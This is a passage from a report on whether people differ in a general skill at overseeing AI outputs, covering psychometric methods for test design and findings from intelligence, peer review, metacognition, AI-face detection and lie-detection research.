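In the example, four loadings of 0.55 add up to 2.19, which squared is 4.8. The variance of the total score is 4 for the tests themselves plus 12 × 0.30 for their correlations, or 7.6. So ωh is 4.8 / 7.6, or 0.63. The total score has a reliability of 0.79, so the remaining 0.16 of its variance that is reliable is skill at particular task types.

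This calculation relies on knowing that each test has a reliability of 0.60. With only one score per test, the correlations among the four tests cannot separate skill at one task type from luck, because both affect only that test's score. Zinbarg and colleagues note that a group factor needs at least three tests, unless the experimenter makes extra assumptions. The easiest solution is to split each 30-item test into three parts of ten. Parts of the same test should then correlate at about 0.33 and parts of different tests at about 0.17, and the difference reflects the skills specific to each task type.

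A total score can be highly reliable even when the general factor is weak. In *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire*, a study of a questionnaire about watching other people move, the total score had a reliability of 0.915 but an ωh of only 0.548, compared with an ωh of 0.89 in the mental toughness study. By a common rule of thumb, ωh should be at least 0.80 and the general factor should account for at least 70% of the variance that the items share. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* used these cut-offs and sensibly treated them as guides rather than decision rules. The example misses both, with an ωh of 0.63 and 50% of the shared variance, so a manager should look at people's scores for each task type as well as their totals.

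Estimates of ωh depend on the method used. Zinbarg and colleagues compared seven methods on simulated tests with four group factors. When there was no general factor, the true value was 0, but methods based on the first principal component gave 0.25 to 0.34 on average, and coefficient alpha gave 0.53 to 0.69. With 12 tests and a weak general factor, the true value was 0.34, but the first principal component gave 0.91. Methods that explicitly modelled the group factors were much more accurate. They conclude that researchers should stop using alpha and the first principal component to estimate ωh.

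### Splitting the variance by person and task

An experimenter can estimate the same quantities without factor analysis by splitting the differences in scores into three components. The person component reflects that some people do better than others on every task. The person-by-task component reflects that some people do unusually well on particular tasks, given their overall level and the difficulty of the task. The third component is chance. In the example, the three components are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, respectively.

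To separate the person-by-task component from chance, the experimenter needs two scores per person on each task type, from separate halves of the test or separate sittings. With a general component of 0.30 and a person-by-task component of 0.30, half of the lasting differences between people are general (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30)).

This way of dividing the variance makes it easy to plan a test. The general share of a person's average score is

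person / (person + person-by-task / number of task types + chance / number of tests)

With one test of each of four task types, that is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.075 + 0.10), or 0.63, the same as ωh. Doubling the length of every test would raise it to 0.71. Adding four more task types, with tests of the original length, would use the same number of items as doubling and raise it to 0.77. A single code test could not exceed 0.50 at any length, because its score would always include skill that matters only for code. So an employer who wants to measure general overseeing skill should use short tests of many kinds of work rather than a long test of one kind.

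The person component averages over all pairs of tasks, though. It is 0.30 both in the example and in the version with two added group factors. The experimenter still has to look at the individual correlations to see whether some task types form groups.

### How many people to test

An experimenter needs about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 takes about 85 people, and detecting one of 0.10 takes about 780.

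Planning for an observed correlation of 0.20 is reasonable. If the tests are as reliable as those in the example, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between the true skills. Shorter tests require more people because they are less reliable. If each person checked only ten items per task type, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did for code, reliability would fall to about 0.33, the example's observed correlations would fall to 0.17, and the experimenter would need about 280 people instead of 85.

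Detecting a correlation is also easier than estimating its size. If 194 people produce an observed correlation of 0.20, the corrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.55. Such a study could show that oversight skills are related, but not whether the relationship is strong enough for a manager to use in hiring.

### False common factors

People who care about the test will try harder on all four parts. If some measure of effort correlates at 0.55 with every score, effort alone would produce all the correlations in the example. If it correlates at 0.40, subtracting its influence leaves a correlation of (0.30 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.17. Adjusting for time spent, the obvious measure of effort, may also remove some real skill, since a good overseer may take longer because they think of more things to check. Paying a random half of the participants for accuracy is a better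 approach. If the correlations are much weaker in that half, effort was probably responsible for some of them.

Reading ability is harder to avoid, because all four tests consist mostly of text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues make the general point in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) that a test of numerical reasoning should not measure language proficiency. An experimenter can add a reading test that involves no flawed outputs, as well as a general intelligence test, and see how much of the common factor each accounts for. If the factor is mostly reading ability, it might still help a manager choose overseers, but an ordinary reading test would be cheaper.

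Response bias creates a false common factor when the score is the number of flaws caught, because people who object readily score well on every type of task. When this happens, the people who catch the most flaws in code also raise the most false alarms on persuasion. Scoring with d′, which measures discrimination, removes most of this problem. The experimenter should also correlate people's values of c, which measures readiness to object, across task types, since that readiness could be a general trait even if discrimination is not.

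Revelle and Condon distinguish lasting traits from temporary states, such as alertness. Someone who slept badly may do worse on all four tests that day, which makes the tests correlate more than the underlying skills do. If tests taken on different days correlate less than tests taken on the same day, part of the common factor came from temporary states.

Finally, the scores may correlate only because the sample combines groups with different overall ability. If it includes 100 experienced engineers and 100 people recruited online, the engineers may do better on all four tests, which would make the scores correlate even if they are unrelated within each group. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) addresses a similar problem with AI models, where larger models tend to do better on every benchmark. Removing the effect of model size cut the first eigenvalue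 from 11.70 to 9.34, so size explained some of the common factor but far from all of it. With people, the experimenter can subtract the effects of education and experience, or calculate the correlations within each group.

### Real factors that a study can miss

If a common factor is hidden only because the tests are short, the two halves of each test will also correlate weakly, and correcting for unreliability will partly restore the correlations between tests.

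Uneven difficulty is a separate problem. Scores on a test as easy as the FindTheFlaws code items were for expert programmers can't correlate strongly with anything, a problem that is visible in a histogram of the scores. Uneven difficulty can also produce spurious group factors, because two easy tests may correlate with each other more than either does with a hard one. A pilot is worth running to find items that roughly half to three quarters of people get right.

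Using a pre-selected sample distorts the results most, and an employer studying its own staff will nearly always have one. Suppose the sample includes only the top half of scorers on the code test. The correlation between code and persuasion scores then drops from 0.30 to 0.19. If the employer instead keeps the top half on the two scores added together, the correlation becomes −0.19. Good code checkers would then appear to be worse at checking persuasion, because anyone with a low score on one test needed a high score on the other to be selected.

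Selection can happen unintentionally. Revelle and Condon describe a Scottish study in which people took the same ability test at 11 and again at 80. The scores correlated at 0.66, but children with low scores were less likely to be in the sample 69 years later. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.73. An employer can make a similar correction if it has kept the scores of rejected applicants, but testing all applicants before choosing any is simpler.

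### A common factor without a common cause

Suppose the experimenter has dealt with all of this and the four skills really do correlate at 0.50. The correlations still don't establish that a single mental trait, such as sharp reasoning or scepticism, makes people better or worse at all four tasks. Psychologists have argued for a century over the same inference about intelligence. Scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively, and many researchers attribute this to a general factor called g.

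Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916, in which the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on some of them at random. In overseeing AI, the bonds could be habits like looking up a citation, trying an extreme case or rereading the question. Suppose there are 100 relevant bonds and each task type uses 50. Any two task types will share about 25, half of what each one uses, so the skills will correlate at about 0.50. These correlations fit the one-factor model perfectly, although only about six bonds are involved in all four tasks.

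*Measuring mental capacity* (2013) found that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. In *A gaggle of g's* (2025), Tredoux argues that if every bond can contribute to any test, then each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided the general factor into parts. That seems right mathematically, but a manager planning a training course would still want to know whether there is one ability to improve or many.

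Critics have also raised empirical problems with Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests, which one would expect to use few bonds, are strongly related to g. Remembering digits forwards and backwards seems to need many of the same bonds, yet the two tests correlate only modestly. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the evidence behind these objections is robust.

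Another alternative, mutualism, is that skills help each other grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), introduce it by comparing the mind to a lake. Suppose that lakes with better water also have more plants and more kinds of animals. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but biologists have another explanation available, which is that the parts of an ecosystem affect each other. In the model, each mental skill grows towards a limit of its own, and other skills raise the level it reaches. Once growth stops, the equations reduce to

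level of a skill = its own limit + M × (sum of the levels of the other skills)

where M is the strength of the help, if it is the same for every pair. With four skills whose limits vary equally and are completely independent of each other, an M of about 0.16 is enough to make the skills correlate at 0.50. No common cause is involved. As van der Maas and Kan's paper points out, a mutualism model with equal help between all skills implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. The four-test example is precisely this case, so testing more people in the same way could never tell the two apart.

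Other kinds of evidence might distinguish these explanations. Under mutualism, skills start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop. Gilles Gignac objected that g is stable from about age three, and van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was incorrect. An experimenter could test new overseers, then test them again after a year of varied work. Rising correlations would suggest that the skills are strengthening each other, but flat correlations wouldn't rule this out, because adults bring so much earlier learning to the job. Training experiments are more direct. If practice at checking code also improves people's checking of persuasion, even where the tasks share no obvious steps, that would favour mutualism or a single trainable cause over Thomson's bonds.

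### A factor in a population and the breadth of one person

A general factor describes how people differ from each other, so an individual cannot have one. If everyone on a team were equally excellent at all four task types, their scores would have no differences to correlate, so no factor would appear even though every member was a broadly skilled overseer. The invented scores for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev showed little sign of a general factor, but Ben was consistently good and Dev was consistently poor.

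Even with the example's true correlation of 0.50, about a third of people are better at overseeing one task, code or persuasion, than the other by more than one standard deviation. A manager who relied on the general factor to assign people to tasks would misplace many of them.

The manager can only judge how broad one person's skill is from that person's own scores. One approach is to grade the items by difficulty in advance, then check whether the person catches nearly all the flaws up to some level in every type of task. This distinguishes someone who catches easy flaws across all tasks from someone who catches very subtle flaws in code but misses obvious ones in persuasion, even if their total scores are the same.

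But measuring a person's profile reliably takes more testing than measuring their total score. The difference between two scores contains the luck from both tests, while much of the skill cancels out because both tests measure it. In the example, each test has a reliability of 0.60, but the difference between a person's scores on two of them has a reliability of (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.43. More than half of the variation in these differences is therefore chance, so an applicant who does much better on code than on persuasion should take both tests again before being assigned to code alone.

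## What research on human abilities leads one to expect

If skill at overseeing AI behaves like other mental abilities, scores on the four task types should correlate positively, as scores on almost all mental tests do. But the correlation between any two short tests is modest. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) gave 250 American adults tests of vocabulary, grammatical reasoning and picturing where holes punched in a folded sheet of paper would be once it was unfolded. The scores correlated at 0.23 to 0.29. Every test had a reliability above 0.70, so correcting for unreliability would raise these figures to about 0.41 at most.

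### General, broad and narrow abilities

The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged abilities in three layers. General intelligence, or g, is at the top and affects performance on every test to some degree. Below it are about eight broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, knowledge acquired through language and schooling, visual perception, and speed. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling. Two tests tend to correlate most strongly when they share a narrow ability, less when they share only a broad one, and least when they share only g.

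Checking code and checking mathematics both require step-by-step reasoning within formal rules, so they should draw on the same broad reasoning ability. Checking persuasion and checking factual claims should both draw on verbal comprehension and general knowledge. Because g should contribute to all four task types, all six pairs should correlate positively, with code and mathematics correlating most strongly. A general factor plus two group factors would produce this pattern.

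The prediction depends on guessing from a task's appearance which abilities it uses, and such guesses can be wrong. For example, according to earlier research that Chow and colleagues cite, what different face recognition tests have in common is largely independent of memory, processing speed and general cognitive ability, even though recognising faces seems to depend on memory.

Also, people taking an ability test know there is a problem to solve, whereas an overseer has to suspect one. Most of the failed attempts in Dissanayake and colleagues' study went wrong at this step, and an intelligence test doesn't measure whether someone would think to look for a problem. An AI company probably hires its overseers from a fairly narrow band of educated people, which would shrink any correlation due to g among its staff.

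### Expertise in one field

Much of what looks like general talent in experts is knowledge of a single field. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master and weaker players chess positions for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master did far better on positions from real games but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Experienced programmers may similarly notice a missing boundary check by recognising a pattern they have seen many times, but that experience won't help them notice a misquoted court ruling.

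This is compatible with a general ability, which can affect how fast people learn what they practice. *Is domain-general object recognition ability a novel construct?* (Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had to learn from feedback to classify white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. Those with better general object recognition learned more quickly.

A general factor might therefore be easy to see among novices and hard to see in a team of specialists. Suppose that code and persuasion scores correlate at 0.30 among programmers and among lawyers, and that each profession outscores the other in its own field by one standard deviation. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the correlation is (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25), or 0.04, and anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the skills are unrelated.

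### Planted errors in peer review

Scientific peer reviewers do a job much like an overseer's, and experimenters have tested them too by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they caught most often was biased assignment of patients to treatments, which over 60% of them noticed.

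Reviewers also differed from each other by more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the 2.58 average. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same chance of catching every error. A standard formula puts the reliability at about 0.55, which is respectable for a nine-item test, and the true value is probably somewhat higher because some errors were easier to catch than others. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers in a nine-error experiment identified one error or none.

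But with no sound papers for comparison, those differences may partly reflect patience or readiness to object rather than the ability to tell flawed papers from sound ones. The averages also can't show whether the reviewers who did best on the first paper did best on the other two, which a manager would most want to know.

Credentials are a poor guide to who reviews well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal whose editors rated every review from 1 to 5. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal or statistics, and experience of leading a funded project did not predict better reviews. Working in a university-operated hospital and having finished training less than ten years earlier weakly predicted them. All the background information combined predicted whether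 a review would be good barely better than guessing (area under the curve of 0.52 or 0.53).

Some of this weakness may come from the sample, since the journal stopped using reviewers who regularly got the lowest ratings. The ratings are also editors' opinions of the reviews, not counts of the errors caught. The earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise disagree. In one, reviewers had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. In another, at the *BMJ*, younger reviewers and those trained in statistics or epidemiology wrote better reviews, but these characteristics together explained only 2% of the variation in quality.

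Practice does not seem to help much either. According to Science News' *Peer review*, Callaham later analysed 14 years of reviews at the same journal and found that reviewers got worse with experience. Training had small effects in Schroter and colleagues' experiment, and Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from the available trials that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

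### Working memory and code review

Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, looked for a mental ability that predicts who finds defects in code. They asked people, mostly professional developers, to review three changes to a text editor: a small one with 3 defects and two large ones with 9 and 10. Almost all the defects were planted. The 50 people who finished found an average of 1.76 of the 3 defects in the small change and about 35% of those in each large one. Then 45 of them took a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. They had to remember sequences of letters while solving arithmetic problems.

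Working memory was almost unrelated to the total number of defects people found, with a rank correlation of 0.05. But six of the defects were hard to find without combining information from different parts of the code. One was a call that supplied two values in the wrong order, and the definition showing the right order was elsewhere. For these six, the rank correlation was 0.24, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37 if both scores follow bell curves, compared with a rank correlation of −0.01 for the other defects.

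With six defects and 45 people, this evidence is only suggestive. Half of the participants scored at least 45 out of 50 on the memory test, so it could hardly separate the best from the good. Many people also dropped out during the large reviews, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient. Overall, time mattered more than memory. It was the only factor strong enough to enter the researchers' model of all defects, where it explained 28% of the variation.

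If the result holds up, finding two defects in the same program can depend on different abilities. Proofs and long arguments also contain errors that can only be found by comparing distant passages. An overseer with a good working memory might be better at finding such errors in every task type, but no better at finding local errors. An experimenter who sorted items only by task type would miss this, so it would be sensible to also record how much of an output a person must hold in mind to see each flaw.

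### Forecasting

Irving and Askell took the idea of superjudges from the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and economics, and the researchers scored their forecasts once the outcomes were clear. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. Superforecasters were the top 2% in a given year, and about 70% of them kept that status the next year.

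The questions ranged over elections, wars and markets, so the skill was not confined to one subject. But the task was always to estimate a probability, follow the news and revise the estimate. A correlation of 0.65 across years is therefore more like a test's reliability than a correlation between different types of task. The project also put superforecasters in teams together after their first year, which probably helped them stay ahead. The nearest equivalent in overseeing AI would be a person who checks code well one year and different code well the next. Forecasting research gives some reason to expect this, but it doesn't show whether the same person can judge a persuasive essay.

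### Reading other people

Researchers have asked almost the same question about the ability to judge other people. In *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy*, Schlegel, Boone and Hall (2017) examined whether this ability is one skill or many by collecting 622 correlations between 135 tests, from samples totalling 13,683 participants. The tests covered judgements of emotions, intentions, personality traits and truthfulness, among other things.

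The average correlation was 0.19. Tests correlated more strongly when they covered similar judgements and used similar methods, which suggests clusters of related skills. The average must be low partly because the tests are unreliable. If their reliability was a typical 0.60, the underlying skills would correlate at about 0.32, so even then a person who reads emotions well would often be mediocre at reading personality.

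Earlier studies had found only weak links between recognising emotions and judging personality. In *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, Jaksic and Schlegel (2020) suspected that this was because participants in those studies had judged too few people, sometimes only one and never more than six. They had 121 participants judge eight traits in each of 30 strangers, shown in photographs or short videos. Participants who were better at recognising emotions were also better at judging personality, at least on scores that measure how well a person can tell one stranger from another.

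The choice of score matters here for much the same reason as in overseeing AI. Most people rate themselves as quite agreeable, so a judge who describes every stranger as a typical person can match the strangers' self-ratings fairly well without noticing anything about them. Likewise, an overseer who accepts every output will be right most of the time if most outputs are sound.

### Knowing when one is right

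An overseer who can tell which of their verdicts are unreliable can pass those outputs to someone else. Psychologists call this kind of self-monitoring metacognition. The usual measure is metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′), which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, relative to how well they do the task.

The skill of knowing when to doubt oneself appears to be partly general. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) measured metacognitive efficiency on two memory tasks, a visual task and a task of executive function (the control of one's own thinking). Five of the six correlations in efficiency between tasks were clearly above zero, including some between tasks on which performance did not correlate, such as visual perception and memory for facts. So people might differ consistently in how well they know when to doubt themselves,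 even if skill at finding flaws is specific to each type of task.

*Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (2018) reports that among 96 people, metacognitive efficiency on a visual task and a memory task correlated at 0.31, or 0.25 with influential outliers included. In both tasks, people chose between two options. As the title indicates, the association depends on the kind of task, so it might be weaker in a test where overseers accept or flag single outputs. These results lend some support to the UK AI Security Institute's proposal to give less weight to poorly calibrated raters. But with a correlation of 0.31, many raters who know when to doubt their judgments about code will not know when to doubt their judgments about persuasion.

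Overconfidence is the gap between how well people think they did and how well they did. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024) reviews the debate over whether some people are overconfident in general. In one earlier study, overconfidence on reasoning, numeracy and perception tasks correlated at 0.18 to 0.39. In another, three kinds of overconfidence correlated at 0.22 to 0.59 across tests of geography, history, literature and science.

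Critics reply that the task matters more than the person, and that people tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones. Binnendyk and Pennycook's own data show a large effect of the task. On average, their participants thought they had solved 4.4 of six trick questions but had solved only 2.8. On six numeracy questions, the same people's average estimate and average score were both 3.3.

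The correlations between people's overconfidence on different tests could also reflect ordinary intelligence rather than a separate trait. Researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting a person's real score from their estimate of it, so someone who does badly on two tests will tend to look overconfident on both. Binnendyk and Pennycook avoided this problem by flashing images so hard to make out that people's estimates of their own scores were unrelated to their real scores. People who still thought they had done well were also worse at telling true news headlines from false ones. This is one of the few results in this area that bears directly on checking factual claims, although the headlines did not come from AI models.

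### A general ability to recognise objects

Vision researchers long studied the recognition of faces, cars or birds as separate skills. The raw correlations seemed to justify this. Smithson and Gauthier report that correlations between scores on memory tests for different kinds of familiar objects range from 0.02 (cars and leaves) to 0.56 (butterflies and leaves). In one dataset, the average was 0.33.

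More thorough measurement instead pointed to a general ability. In an experiment that Smithson and Gauthier describe, Richler and colleagues invented five categories of objects and tested people on each category in three ways. Once the statistical model had separated out measurement error and the peculiarities of each test, one underlying dimension accounted for 89% of the variance in ability across the five categories. Smithson and Gauthier call this domain-general object recognition ability, or o, the ability to tell apart similar members of a category, such as two keys or two birds. It predicts success at tasks as different as finding lung nodules in medical images and reading music.

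Two single tests can correlate at only 0.33 even when they measure something close to one shared ability, so a low correlation between two tests of AI oversight would not rule out a general skill. The evidence for a shared ability probably became stronger partly because the experimenters used invented objects, which removed differences in experience. Experimenters can't do that for code, but they can test each type of task in several formats. With only one format per type, they could easily mistake quirks of the tests for separate skills.

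### Spotting AI-generated faces

Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested whether o predicts who can tell real faces from AI-generated ones. Their test had 75 pairs of faces, each with one photograph and one image from StyleGAN, an image generator from around 2020. People saw most pairs for 1.5 seconds and then clicked on the side where the real face had been. Because every pair contained exactly one real face, a general tendency to call faces fake could not affect anyone's score. Some people were consistently better at this than others. The test had a reliability of 0.80, and when 100 people took it again a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.70.

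In the first study, 250 people also took two tests of recognising faces and two of recognising invented objects. Scores on the AI test correlated at 0.22 with object recognition and 0.20 with face recognition. They were essentially uncorrelated with self-reported experience with AI (−0.03) and only very weakly correlated with confidence (0.08).

Object and face recognition were related, so Chow and colleagues used a model that estimates the abilities behind the tests and what each one adds to predicting AI-face detection. The two abilities correlated at 0.81. Object recognition predicted detection with a standardised coefficient of 0.49, and face recognition added nothing. The model accounted for 23% of the reliable differences between people. In a second model, which treated face recognition as a branch of object recognition, the coefficient for object recognition was 0.37 and the model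 accounted for 14% of those differences.

The second study replaced the face tests with the three intelligence tests described earlier and recruited another 250 people. Scores on the AI test correlated at 0.20 with object recognition and at 0.08 with general intelligence (95% interval −0.05 to 0.20). In the full model, o again predicted detection, with a coefficient of 0.43, and intelligence added nothing to the prediction.

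The evidence that object recognition helps is fairly good, since the effect appeared in both studies, but the evidence that nothing else helps is weaker. All of these results come from people who passed every attention check. In the paper's *Supplemental information*, when careless participants stay in the sample, the first study's coefficient for o falls from 0.49 to 0.17, and face recognition appears to matter almost as much. When two abilities correlate at 0.81, including or excluding a few dozen people can change which one appears to matter. In the same supplement's comparison for the second study, the coefficient changed much less, from 0.40 without careless participants to 0.36 with them.

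The test was also somewhat unfavourable to intelligence, since three short tasks are a thin measure of g. The gap between 0.20 and 0.08 could be chance, as a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Chow and colleagues had to change their planned model after seeing the data because it produced impossible values. When they shortened the AI test to 60 pairs for the second study, one reason they would keep a hard pair was that it correlated with object recognition, which may have tilted the test slightly towards o. In the raw scores, face recognition skills predicted who could tell real from fake almost as well as object recognition did, although the university's announcement, *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, states that they did not predict it.

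It isn't yet clear what people with high o do differently. Speed is probably not the explanation. When 51 other people had unlimited time, average accuracy rose from 65% to 73%, but the same pairs remained hard. Chow and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate cues in each image, such as skin texture and hair, and compared the ratings with people's choices. People tended to draw the wrong conclusion from the cues in AI faces. Those with low o seemed to rely more on obvious cues of any kind, although the difference wasn't significant for any single cue.

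StyleGAN images are old by now, and Chow and colleagues did not assume that their result would hold for newer generators. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) extended it to faces from ChatGPT-4o. In two studies, with 68 and 101 people, participants had to distinguish these faces from poor webcam photographs. Most people could see a difference between the two kinds of image, but most of those who could called the polished AI faces real. Object recognition ability predicted who attached the right labels, even after controlling for general intelligence. People who reversed the labels would get a strongly negative d′ on an oversight test. This would look like incompetence, but they might only need to be told which signs to trust.

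### Super-recognisers and training

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. If face recognition adds nothing, any advantage they have with AI faces should come from their object recognition. They do have some advantage. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis, Bunce and colleagues, 2025) compared 283 super-recognisers with 381 ordinary participants, and the super-recognisers were better both at detecting synthetic faces and at telling them from real ones. Untrained ordinary participants did worse than chance.

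*Too good to be true* reports a similar result for 36 super-recognisers, who outperformed a typical sample by 15% but a group of motivated, higher-performing participants by only 7%. Ordinary effort and ability may therefore account for about half of the 15% gap. People with better face recognition were also better at spotting AI faces. The researchers attribute this to AI faces being unusually average, which super-recognisers correctly take as a sign of a fake.

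This conflicts with Chow and colleagues' account, but perhaps less than it seems to. Face and object recognition are closely correlated, so most super-recognisers probably have high o as well, and comparing them with other people doesn't show which ability explains the difference. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to find people with excellent face recognition but ordinary object recognition.

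Gray and colleagues also tried a short training procedure that pointed out flaws in the way a generator draws faces. It helped both groups by about the same amount, though earlier training programmes had mixed results. If the benefit of training doesn't depend on talent, training would not close the gap between the two groups, and an employer who wants the best detectors should select for talent and then train the people selected.

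### Why AI-made is not the same as flawed

An overseer already knows that the output came from an AI system and has to judge whether it is any good, which is a different task from recognizing AI-made material. A synthetic face contains no claims to check, and a correct proof is still correct if a model wrote it. Someone good at recognizing AI-made material could even be a worse overseer if they flagged outputs for sounding like AI.

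The face test also leaves out most of what makes oversight hard. People choose within a few seconds, with no sources to look up and no chain of reasoning to follow. Intelligence could matter a great deal for checking mathematics even if it is useless for the face test.

The studies are more useful as an example of how a new detection skill can fit into the hierarchy of abilities. A decade ago, hardly anyone had a reason to judge whether a face was synthetic, but a stable ability that people already had predicted who could do it. The best predictor was broader than face recognition and narrower than general intelligence. A search for a general overseeing skill should therefore test abilities at that middle level, such as comparing distant parts of a text or knowing when to doubt oneself, as well as general intelligence.

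### The correlations to expect between task types

| Skill | Tasks compared | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Vocabulary, grammatical reasoning, paper folding | 0.23 to 0.29 | Chow and colleagues |
| Reading other people | 135 tests of many kinds | 0.19 on average | Schlegel and colleagues |
| Metacognitive efficiency | Vision and memory, in the same format | 0.31 | *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency* |
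| Overconfidence | Reasoning, numeracy, perception | 0.18 to 0.39 | Binnendyk and Pennycook |
| Object recognition | Different familiar categories, in the same format | 0.02 to 0.56, average 0.33 | Smithson and Gauthier |

Most of these correlations are between 0.2 and 0.4. The higher ones tend to come from tasks that share a format, and tests of code, mathematics, persuasion and factual claims will differ in format as well as content. Observed scores on the four task types will therefore probably correlate at between 0.15 and 0.35, with the correlation between code and mathematics near the top of that range or above it. If each test has a reliability of 0.60, the underlying skills would correlate at roughly 0.25 to 0.6. A study of a few hundred people could detect correlations of this size, but they would be too weak for a manager to base hiring decisions on.

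These expectations are extrapolated from other skills, and none of the figures in the table comes from people searching long documents for hidden flaws. The figures are still useful for spotting results that need a second look. If a study finds no correlation between checking code and checking persuasion, the experimenter should suspect that the tests were too short or the participants were specialists before concluding that the skills are separate. If it finds an uncorrected correlation above 0.5, the most likely explanation is that some participants tried much harder than others.

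## Whether some people are better at detecting lies and misleading arguments

Decades of psychological research on lie detection look discouraging for anyone hoping to hire talented overseers. In the usual experiment, judges watch or listen to recordings of strangers and say whether each one is lying or telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Treating lies as flawed outputs gives a d′ of 0.20, compared with 0.62 to 1.26 for the programmers, teachers and clinicians in the earlier table.

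### How much judges really differ

Even if average accuracy is near chance, there could be a few excellent judges among many poor ones. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, looked for differences in judges' accuracy in 247 samples. Accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.78 percentage points, but lie detection tests tend to be short, and luck alone produces a wide spread of scores on a short test.

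Bond and DePaulo removed the effect of luck by using the fact that it averages out as a test gets longer, while real differences between people remain. The spread due to luck on a test with n senders is proportional to 1/√n, so they regressed the spread in each sample on 1/√n and extended the line to 1/√n = 0, which represents an infinitely long test. On such a test, only 0.80 percentage points of spread would remain.

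Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, used the regression to predict the spread for tests of 12 and 18 senders. Their predictions fit this line:

spread in accuracy = 0.80 + 45.7 / √n

That gives a spread of 14.0 percentage points when each judge assesses 12 senders and 11.6 when each assesses 18. If every judge had the same 54% chance of being right about every sender, luck alone would produce spreads of 14.4 and 11.7 points, so differences in skill explain almost none of the spread. The top scorers were right 75.70% of the time, close to the 76.44% expected from luck alone.

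Bond and DePaulo applied the same correction to judges' readiness to believe people and to senders' credibility, which is the share of judges who believe a given sender. The ranges below combine their estimates with the averages from 2006.

| | Corrected standard deviation | Range covering about 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 0.80 points | 52% to 56% |
| Share of statements a judge believes | 5.13 points | 47% to 67% |
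| Share of judges who believe a sender | 11.58 points | 34% to 80% |

The 0.80 is probably too low. Luck and real differences add up as variances, not as standard deviations, so the true relationship is slightly curved, and a straight line extended to zero luck underestimates the real differences. If judges' real accuracy varied by 3 points, a line fitted to tests of 8 to 50 senders would put that variation at only about 0.9 points. Law and colleagues report that the meta-analysis also estimated the reliability of accuracy scores, at 0.13 by one method and 0.22 by another. With an observed spread of 12.78 points, a reliability of 0.13 implies real differences of about 4.6 points. Even then, a judge better than 97.5% of the others would be right only about 63% of the time.

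### The dispute over expert lie detectors

Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist who had looked for exceptional lie detectors, objected that most of these experiments had students judging lies with little at stake, and that skill might show only when professionals judge serious lies. As Law and colleagues describe it, the meta-analysis found the same lack of differences regardless of the judges' experience or how motivated the people being judged were. This answers the objection fairly well for professionals but less well for high stakes, because the motivated people in these experiments could win a prize by lying well, and a suspect facing prison may behave differently.

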